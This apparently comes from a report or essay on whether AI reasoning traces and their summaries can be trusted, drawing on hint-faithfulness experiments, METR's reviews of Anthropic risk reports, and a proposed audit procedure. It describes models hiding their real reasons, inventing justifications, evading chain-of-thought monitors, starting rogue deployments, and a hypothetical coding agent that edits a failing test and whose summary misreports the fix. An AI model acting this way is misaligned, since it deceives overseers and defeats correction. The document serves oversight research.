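A summary that matched its trace perfectly would still mislead if the trace were wrong about how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tested traces for this problem in 2025 by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". When a model had evidently used the hint, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it.

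Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time. In most of the settings, fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces mentioned using the hint, and the traces often contained made-up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

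Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning, so it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on a more difficult task. Both models are now old, but the experiment still clearly shows that a long and sensible trace can omit what decided the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of models giving explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. In one, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had reasoned backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a remembered pattern for numbers of about that size,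 but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits.

A model can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The answer is right, but it cannot have come from the written steps. A good trace reader would spot the contradiction, but a summariser that wrote 13 throughout would remove the only visible sign that the trace was incomplete.

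METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that critics demand too much of reasoning traces. It treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and argues that most safety work may not need a record of every mental step. This is persuasive for long tasks, because a model that needs notes to plan complicated sabotage will probably leave signs of it in them. It is less reassuring for a decision like the kettle refund, which a capable model could make without notes.

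### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

Even an imperfect trace usually contains more than the answer does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured the difference using 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

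| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, but in 5,820 of those (63%) the answer did not. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its trace in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers, although 93% of its traces did.

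Where models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When a professor's opinion had influenced the answer, the acknowledgment appeared in both places 58.8% of the time. But when a model had used leaked or unauthorised information, the acknowledgment appeared only in the trace 62.7% of the time.

Young found the hint in 88% of traces, far more than Anthropic did, but the two experiments used different models and measured different things. Anthropic measured whether a model admitted using the hint, whereas Young counted any appearance of the words, even if the model mentioned the professor and then claimed to have ignored the advice.

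Some of Young's search words, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", are also common in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand words is much more likely to contain one than a short answer is, so the 55.4% may be too high. Young points out that the search also missed paraphrases, and considers the overall effect uncertain.

Young did not look at summaries, but the 5,820 cases where only the trace mentioned the hint are where a summary could help most. They also suggest an easy way to test summaries. A company could add misleading hints to a few thousand questions, pick out the traces that mention using them, and count how many of the summaries mention it too. Because the testers plant the hints, they don't have to search each trace for the facts that matter.

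### Reasoning that never becomes text

All of these tests need a trace that contains reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decrease came from shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models could.

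How OpenAI built the model may be part of the explanation. An ordinary language model passes its text through a stack of layers and then writes one token. To think for longer, it has to write more tokens and read them back. In a looped model, some of the layers process their own output several times before the model writes the next token. These extra passes let it do more computation without producing any text.

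In September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method in Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the design.

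Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping is especially to blame. He argues that looping doesn't suppress the trace but lets a model do more between one word and the next, so it may need fewer written steps, and that a larger ordinary model would have the same advantage. If he is right, traces could keep getting shorter as models improve, whatever design companies choose. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its traces remain legible and informative.

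Astra can also control what it writes in its trace much better than earlier models could. OpenAI had previously found it reassuring that its models were bad at this. It tested them by pairing a question with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

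Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its trace describes sunlight crossing a wooden desk, with a ceramic mug near the window, yet Astra answered correctly. Even a perfectly faithful summary of that trace would describe the desk scene without explaining how Astra reached its answer.

OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, and the company found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. When a task is hard enough to need written steps, the steps still appear, and on most of the tests Astra's longer traces were about as informative as its predecessor's. Summaries of difficult work should therefore still contain plenty of information.

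Short decisions about people are more worrying. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. On questions like these, a user might learn more from the answer than from a summary of the trace.

For the kettle refund, a model that needed fewer written steps might compare the two delivery dates without writing either of them down. Its whole trace could be:

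> Past the 30-day limit. Decline.

A summary that said "the request came after the 30-day limit" would now get full marks for both support and material coverage. The customer is no better off than with the original summary, but the score has improved because coverage counts only the facts in the source, which no longer contains the courier's date. To catch this, a reviewer would have to list the material facts from the order record and courier's log that the model read, as well as from the trace.

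## Outside reviewers who read the unredacted text: Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can compare a summary with the trace and records behind it only if the company provides them. Since 2025 Anthropic has given outsiders similar access for its risk reports, which cover the danger its own models pose. Anthropic leaves some of the evidence out of the published reports, but METR, the nonprofit that defended imperfect reasoning traces as useful for safety work, reads the fuller internal version and publishes its own review.

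### How the reviews began

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the first report on 28 October 2025, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for rules that Anthropic might later adopt. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not zero.

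Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for removing text from the public version. Some passages would have made it easier to misuse a model, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR and an internal team that tests Anthropic's safety arguments could read the unredacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions.

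METR received a draft on 20 August, with the proposed redactions marked. It also saw the internal team's critique, data from earlier safety tests, and staff answers to its questions. METR could see exactly what the public would not, but unlike a judge reviewing a document in private, it could not order Anthropic to restore anything.

### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a verdict on each.

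| Criterion | What METR had to judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much | Fairly little, mostly technical details of how it trains its models and how they differ |
| Justification | Whether the published reasons were sound | They were |
| Balance | Whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness | Reasonable, because disclosure would have helped little or done harm |
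| Materiality | Whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report | Only the evidence on how much more capable the newer models were |

That evidence mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was close to Opus 4. The argument relied partly on a secret estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final public version states that METR received such an estimate but omits the figure. Readers can therefore see which step of the argument depends on hidden evidence and that METR has seen it, though METR could not directly verify the estimate.

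METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. This is useful because readers can see where text has been blacked out, but only someone with both versions can assure them that nobody made unmarked changes to the rest.

As worded, the materiality criterion covers redactions that affect METR's disagreements with Anthropic, but not one that hid METR's main reason for agreeing. A sceptical reader would want to know about both. METR sensibly went further and identified every redaction material to its assessment of the report.

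### A mistake that no redaction hid

In the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one. This was the most valuable part of the review, though it had little to do with redactions. Two of the assumptions were that Anthropic had not trained the models' reasoning traces to look acceptable to people, and that METR was reading raw traces rather than summaries.

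Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the traces had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. The correction mattered because Anthropic was arguing that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and Baker and colleagues had already shown that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to leave them out. METR could not have found the problem by comparing the public and private versions, because Anthropic had not known about it.

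METR also wanted a check that did not depend on Anthropic's official answers, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately. METR had done only one interview by publication, and it found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is good. Judge Brinkema had no such check when the CIA told her that no recordings of its interrogations existed.

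METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this.

### Later reports and evidence left out from the start

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR received a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and applied the same four criteria. METR (2026), published in March, concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have weighed that evidence, so METR's agreement depended less on secret material than a reader might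 assume.

In May, METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section did not adequately support that claim. METR had no redactions to judge, but the section relied on non-public evidence that Anthropic had left out of the text, and METR did not review that decision.

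All four criteria apply to text that somebody wrote and then removed. A company can avoid them, deliberately or not, by leaving sensitive facts out of the draft. The criteria also would not fit reasoning summaries, which have no identifiable removed passages.

### Examples that changed the reviewers' minds

Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, covered the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

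The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A public report can give this false impression even if every statement in it is true. Suppose that the shop in the kettle example uses a second model to check its assistant's refund decisions, and publishes this:

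> In March our checker reviewed 1,000 refusals. It caught 45 of the 50 that were mistaken.

The shop has withheld its notes on the five mistakes the checker missed. Without them, most readers would think the checker was fairly good. The notes show that in all five cases the courier's log contradicted the order record, and the checker never opened the log. Someone who read them would realise that the checker misses a whole class of mistakes. They would also doubt the figure of 50, because the shop may have missed other mistakes of the same kind.

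The published sentences are fully supported, but they omit the most important fact about the checker. Readers can learn from a success rate how often a system fails, but they need examples to see how obvious the failures were and whether they share a cause. Companies also have good reasons to withhold examples, which may contain private data or show an attacker what the monitor misses. So even an honest publisher will tend to remove the evidence that would make readers trust its monitoring less.

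METR's reviewers handled this well by telling the public which way the withheld examples had changed their opinion, without describing the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. A reviewer of reasoning summaries could give the same kind of report, for instance by saying that the model's refund decisions looked less careful in the full traces than in the summaries.

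### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another section of the August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The wording of both versions is partly known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it considered a figure above two plausible.

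The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, especially since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out the company's uncertainty, much as the Iraq white paper had left out "we judge". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

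METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR published a longer study of the same question on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing researchers and reading internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions.

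Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that readers cannot see, and it acknowledged that they therefore have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. The argument is reasonable, because methods for speeding up AI research are valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous in careless hands. It would also justify redacting almost anything informative about the subject, so it is as hard to limit as the mosaic argument.

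METR partly compensated for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is a kind of withholding index, written by the reviewer instead of the company withholding the information. Readers learn from it that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, for example, but they don't learn what these showed. METR warned that it was hard even to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

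### Four companies open their reasoning traces

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw, hidden reasoning traces. They told METR how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

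METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote a single public report from what the companies had approved. None of them had the right to approve the final text, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes after they commented.

METR was unusually frank about what it conceded to get this access. Any company could have left the project without explanation before approving any disclosures, and the public would not have known. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR also sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant,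 and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and these compromises seem tolerable for a first attempt. The most worrying is that companies could withdraw silently. If a company with bad results did so, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was, even if METR wrote every one honestly.

Reviewers who can read a trace may not be able to publish it. In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, again with access to its reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had redacted from the public write-up, including "some longer reasoning trace extracts" and details of the assurances OpenAI had given. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, but they left readers with less of the original text for checking METR's interpretation of the traces.

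### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, regulates how companies redact safety documents. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

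These duties resemble the Justice Department's practice of printing a reason on each redaction in the Mueller report. But the Act does not appoint anyone to compare the redacted and unredacted versions, so a company could describe a redaction inaccurately without anyone outside noticing. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. "Misleading" might cover a report that is accurate in every sentence but still gives a false impression. To prove that a report did this, the state's attorney general would probably need the unredacted text.

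New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. Under that version, developers had to show the state's attorney general their full safety protocols on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

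Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter gives its full safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. The company publishes summaries of these only where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

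The European approach comes closest of these to making a summary auditable, because an official reader has the original whether or not the company wants to withhold anything that year. None of the three sets of rules covers the reasoning summaries that customers see.

### How independent is METR?

METR works by consent. It can read only what a company agrees to show it, and the company has usually had some control over what it publishes:

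| METR publication | What companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Check it for confidential information before publication | Changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Redact facts about themselves, or withdraw silently | Removed some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | Redacted nothing, but suggested minor edits |
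| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Redact anything non-public | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic did not use its strongest power, the veto, even though METR's October review was quite critical. It redacted heavily only when METR had learned a lot of commercially valuable information. This suggests that Anthropic was mostly protecting secrets, as it claims, rather than its reputation.

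The table leaves out anything METR decided not to write. METR has admitted omitting some unflattering claims, and it noted in November that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

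*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company to meet the standards that accountants must meet. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the team behind the November study had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

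Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack a regulator's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss its supervisors. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic fits METR's record less well. A reviewer who was too close would probably not have reported that Anthropic's argument was inadequate in May, or that its monitoring was weaker than it looked in October.

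Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It can still require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and the design of its models, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The November study began before this announcement, and Anthropic could still redact anything non-public from it.

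Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

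Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. A company must be able to punish real leaks, or it would never admit outside reviewers. But other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

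California's SB 53 gives these employees limited protection. It bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate it, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

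## A release procedure for reasoning summaries, worked through

METR reviews a handful of safety reports a year, but AI companies produce reasoning summaries constantly, and no outsider could read each one before its release. The companies therefore have to do most of the checking themselves, in a form that an outsider can test later. The cases from government and AI suggest a procedure for this. No AI company is known to run all of it, although several parts exist as products or published proposals.

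### A trace with secrets and a shortcut

Suppose the shop in the kettle example also uses a coding agent, a model that edits software and runs tests on it. The shop's software sometimes emails a customer two receipts for one order, and a developer asks the agent to fix this. Here is the agent's trace, split into numbered passages:

> 1. The bug report says some customers get two receipts. The error log shows it happening to ines.duarte@example.com on Tuesday.
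> 2. The log also contains the mail server's password, copper-heron-52.
> 3. The program sends the receipt again if the mail server hasn't answered after 5 seconds, so a slow answer means two receipts.
> 4. I can't find how slow the server can be anywhere. It's probably under 30 seconds, so I'll raise the wait to 30.
> 5. 11 of 12 tests pass. In the one that fails, the server answers after 40 seconds and the customer should get one receipt, but the program still sends two.
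> 6. The real fix is to check whether a receipt has already gone out before sending another. That means changing the order database as well.
> 7. It's quicker to change the test so that it accepts two receipts.
> 8. All 12 tests pass now, so I'm done.

The summary will appear on a page where the shop's staff and some outside contractors decide whether to accept the change. The contractors may not open the error log, so the summary has to keep the email address and the password from them. A bad summary might run:

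> I traced the duplicate receipts to slow responses from the mail server. I raised the timeout to 30 seconds, the longest the server can take to respond, and updated a test. All 12 tests now pass.

This gives away no secrets, and a busy contractor would probably approve the change. Customers would still get two receipts whenever the server took more than 30 seconds.

### Listing the facts before writing the summary

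The company first decides who will read the summary and what they will use it for. One model then lists the facts in the trace that are material to that reader, before another model writes the summary. The order matters because someone who starts from a finished summary tends to check what it mentions, as FBI supervisors did with surveillance applications. For the contractors, the list might be:

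| Material fact | Passages |
|---|---|
| Slow answers from the mail server cause the second receipt | 3 |
| The agent raised the wait from 5 to 30 seconds | 3, 4 |
| The agent guessed the figure of 30 | 4 |
| The agent changed a failing test to accept two receipts | 5, 7 |
| The agent knew of a proper fix and did not make it | 6, 7 |
| The error log contains the mail server's password | 2 |

Nobody needs the password itself to judge the change, so it is not on the list. But the fact that it appears in the log is material, because somebody at the shop now has to replace it.

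The model that writes the list should also receive the files the agent changed and the test results, in case the trace leaves something out. In one experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged whether coding agents had cheated, using only the task description, the agent's transcript and the reported result. Across 40 transcripts, it missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than random guessing. This was a small test of one model, but better evidence is easy to supply here. The old and new versions of the edited test show what the agent did even if passage 7 is missing.

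### Writing from a cleaned trace

Before the summariser receives the trace, the company replaces the email address and the password with labels of a fixed length, so the summariser cannot leak them. Software can find email addresses by their form. A password like "copper-heron-52" is harder to find because it looks like ordinary words, so a model probably has to read the passage too.

The summariser then attaches a passage number to each statement it writes. This is a smaller version of the FBI's accuracy file, and the technique is already used for ordinary documents. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, publishes sample code that splits a source into ten-sentence passages and inserts citations into the summary. The numbers are mainly for the company's checks and for outside reviewers, because the shop's contractors can't open the passages.

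A citation helps a reviewer find a passage, but the passage may not support the statement. The bad summary could cite passage 4 for "the longest the server can take", and only someone who noticed the word "probably" there would catch the error. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* warns that summarisers may drop such hedges, as well as places where a model backtracks or corrects itself, but it did not measure how often this happens.

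The procedure therefore needs a separate check for doubt. Software can search the cited passages for words such as "probably", "guess" or "can't find" and send the statement back if it sounds more certain than the passages. This will raise some false alarms and miss doubts the model expressed in other ways.

A good summary of the same trace might run:

> The program sends a second receipt when the mail server is slow to answer. The agent raised the wait from 5 to 30 seconds, but 30 is a guess. One of the 12 tests still failed, and the agent changed it to accept two receipts, so customers can still get duplicates. The agent thought the real fix was to check whether a receipt had already gone out, but it did not add that check. The error log contains the mail server's password. This summary omits a password for security and a customer's email address because it is personal data.

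It refers to "the agent" instead of "I" because a different model wrote it, and readers should know that.

This summary takes longer to produce. Anthropic can stream its summaries with very little delay, but a summariser that works from a list of facts has to wait until the trace is finished, and a checker then has to read the result. In a chat window, the company could show the answer first and add the summary a few seconds later. An agent may work for an hour, so a short wait at the end hardly matters. Anthropic's newer models can also write brief progress updates while they work, which would keep the developer informed.

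The procedure also costs money, since at least two more models have to read every trace. A company could reasonably skip most of it for simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, and keep the full procedure for agents that change things and for decisions about people.

### Labels for what is missing

The last line of the good summary gives the reasons for withholding material, as the labels on the Mueller report's redactions did. The reasons go at the end because a summary has no black boxes to print them on. A short published list of categories, such as personal data, security, dangerous information and confidential instructions, would cover most cases.

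A label can reveal a secret, just as a visible gap can. The label "A password (security)" is harmless here because readers already know from the summary that the log contains a password. But if the shop's refund assistant turned down a customer and added "Withheld: a confidential instruction", the customer would learn that a hidden rule exists.

For categories like this, the company could print "This summary may omit confidential instructions" on every summary, whether or not it had left anything out. Like a Glomar response, this notice would neither confirm nor deny an omission. The company would record any omission and the reason for it in a sealed index for outside reviewers.

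The drawback of the standard notice is that an honest customer can no longer tell whether anything is missing. A company would also be tempted to use it for every awkward category, just as agencies fill their withholding indexes with boilerplate. A reviewer should therefore report how often the notice covered a real omission, and could judge the hidden reasons for those omissions by criteria like those METR applied to Anthropic's redactions.

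### Scoring the two summaries

The bad summary makes five factual statements. The trace supports four of them, but the fifth presents a guess about the server as fact. The summary includes only the first two items on the list of material facts.

Support = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Material coverage = 2 ÷ 6 = 33%

"Updated a test" is true, so it counts towards support. It adds nothing to coverage, because a contractor reading it could not tell that the test had failed or what the agent had done to the test.

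The good summary makes nine statements, all of them supported, and reports all six facts:

Support = 9 ÷ 9 = 100%

Material coverage = 6 ÷ 6 = 100%

The second score depends on which facts are on the list. The shop's privacy officer might add a seventh, that the error log contains customers' email addresses, which the shop may have no right to keep there. The good summary mentions that an address was withheld but not where the agent found it, so its coverage would fall to 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. A label should never count as reporting a fact, because a company could then score 100% by withholding everything and labelling it.

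A company can use these scores to decide whether to release a summary. If a statement lacks support, or a listed fact is missing without a recorded reason, the summariser produces a new version.

The scores can also be used to train the summariser. They must not be used to train the model that writes the trace, because that model could learn to leave awkward facts out of its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of training pressure can weaken monitoring. They trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of the cases in which the model had cheated.

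They also tried to repair the model. Their method samples several traces for the same problem and rewards a trace for making its own output easier to predict than the other traces do. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to evade. With this training, the monitor's catch rate rose to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. This is encouraging, but most of the cheating still goes undetected, so a company would do better to avoid damaging the model in the first place.

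Keeping summary scores from influencing the trace is difficult. The summariser and the reasoning model need separate parameters, or training one will change the other. Choosing between two versions of the reasoning model by their summary scores also puts pressure on the trace, though less. User ratings can influence the trace too, which is easy to overlook. A developer who reads that the agent changed a test may give the session a bad rating, and training the agent on that rating would discourage it from writing such things down. Ratings collected before users see the summary would be safer.

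### One summary per trace, and a log of releases

After the summary passes the checks, the company stores it and shows the same text to everyone who opens that page, so nobody can compare versions.

This does not help when the developer runs the agent again and gets a new trace. Suppose a contractor learns from the first summary that the bug affected a customer on Tuesday, and from the second that it affected a customer in Évora. Neither summary identifies the customer on its own, but if only one person in Évora ordered anything on Tuesday, a contractor with the delivery list can identify her.

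To catch this, the company needs a log of what each reader has received, and the checker has to read the new summary alongside the old ones. All the contractors see the same page, so the log should treat them as one reader. Privacy budgets don't work for sentences, so the checker has to use judgement.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a way to make such a log reliable. The provider attaches a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to each request and each complete response, so both sides can later prove what the user received. A checker could not notice the clue about Évora from the fingerprints alone, so the company would also have to keep the text of the summaries for a while.

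### A commitment to the trace

A reviewer working months later needs to know that the company has not changed the trace since it released the summary. The company can prove this by publishing a commitment, which relies on a hash function. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any text into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function gives 64 characters whether the text is a sentence or a book. Changing "30" to "31" in passage 4 would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

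As soon as the trace ends, and before anyone writes the summary, the company calculates:

C = SHA-256(r ‖ trace)

Here r is a long random number, and the two bars mean that the company joins it to the front of the trace. The company publishes C and keeps r and the trace private. Later it shows both to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the result is C, the trace is the one the company had when it published the commitment.

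The random number protects short traces. Without it, a customer who suspected the refund model had written only "Past the 30-day limit. Decline." could hash that text and a few thousand other guesses and look for a match.

The company can also hash each passage separately with its own random number. If the developer disputes that 30 seconds was a guess, the company can reveal passage 4 and prove it is genuine without exposing the password in passage 2.

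A company with millions of traces can publish one string for the whole batch. It can hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one string is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. A million traces take 20 rounds, so the company can later prove that any one of them was in the batch by supplying 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events that needs only three kilobytes of proof, and notes that a similar public log protects billions of website certificates.

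*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed commitments of this kind for hidden reasoning because customers are billed for reasoning they cannot see. In the four OpenAI models tested, the hidden reasoning was 25 to 46 times as long as the answers.

The same group then built a working version, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The provider turns each piece of the trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and commits to those lists. An auditor requests a random selection of the lists and checks that they match the commitment and are relevant to the answer. The method caught up to 94.7% of attempts to pad the reasoning, but only 40.1% when the padding made up a tenth of it. The auditor reads almost none of the text, which suits a company worried about copying but means the auditor could not discover that a summary had left out the edited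 test.

Where the log is published also matters, because *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator can show tampering but still leaves readers to trust the operator. A company could keep two versions and show each to a different reviewer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this risk with a log of an AI agent's actions. The verifier caught none of the forked logs when the operator kept all the records, but caught all of them after the researchers published the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

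An outside timestamping service would also work, but sending each customer the commitment with the answer is simpler still. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes this for a related purpose, checking that a provider ran the model it promised.

### What a commitment cannot prove
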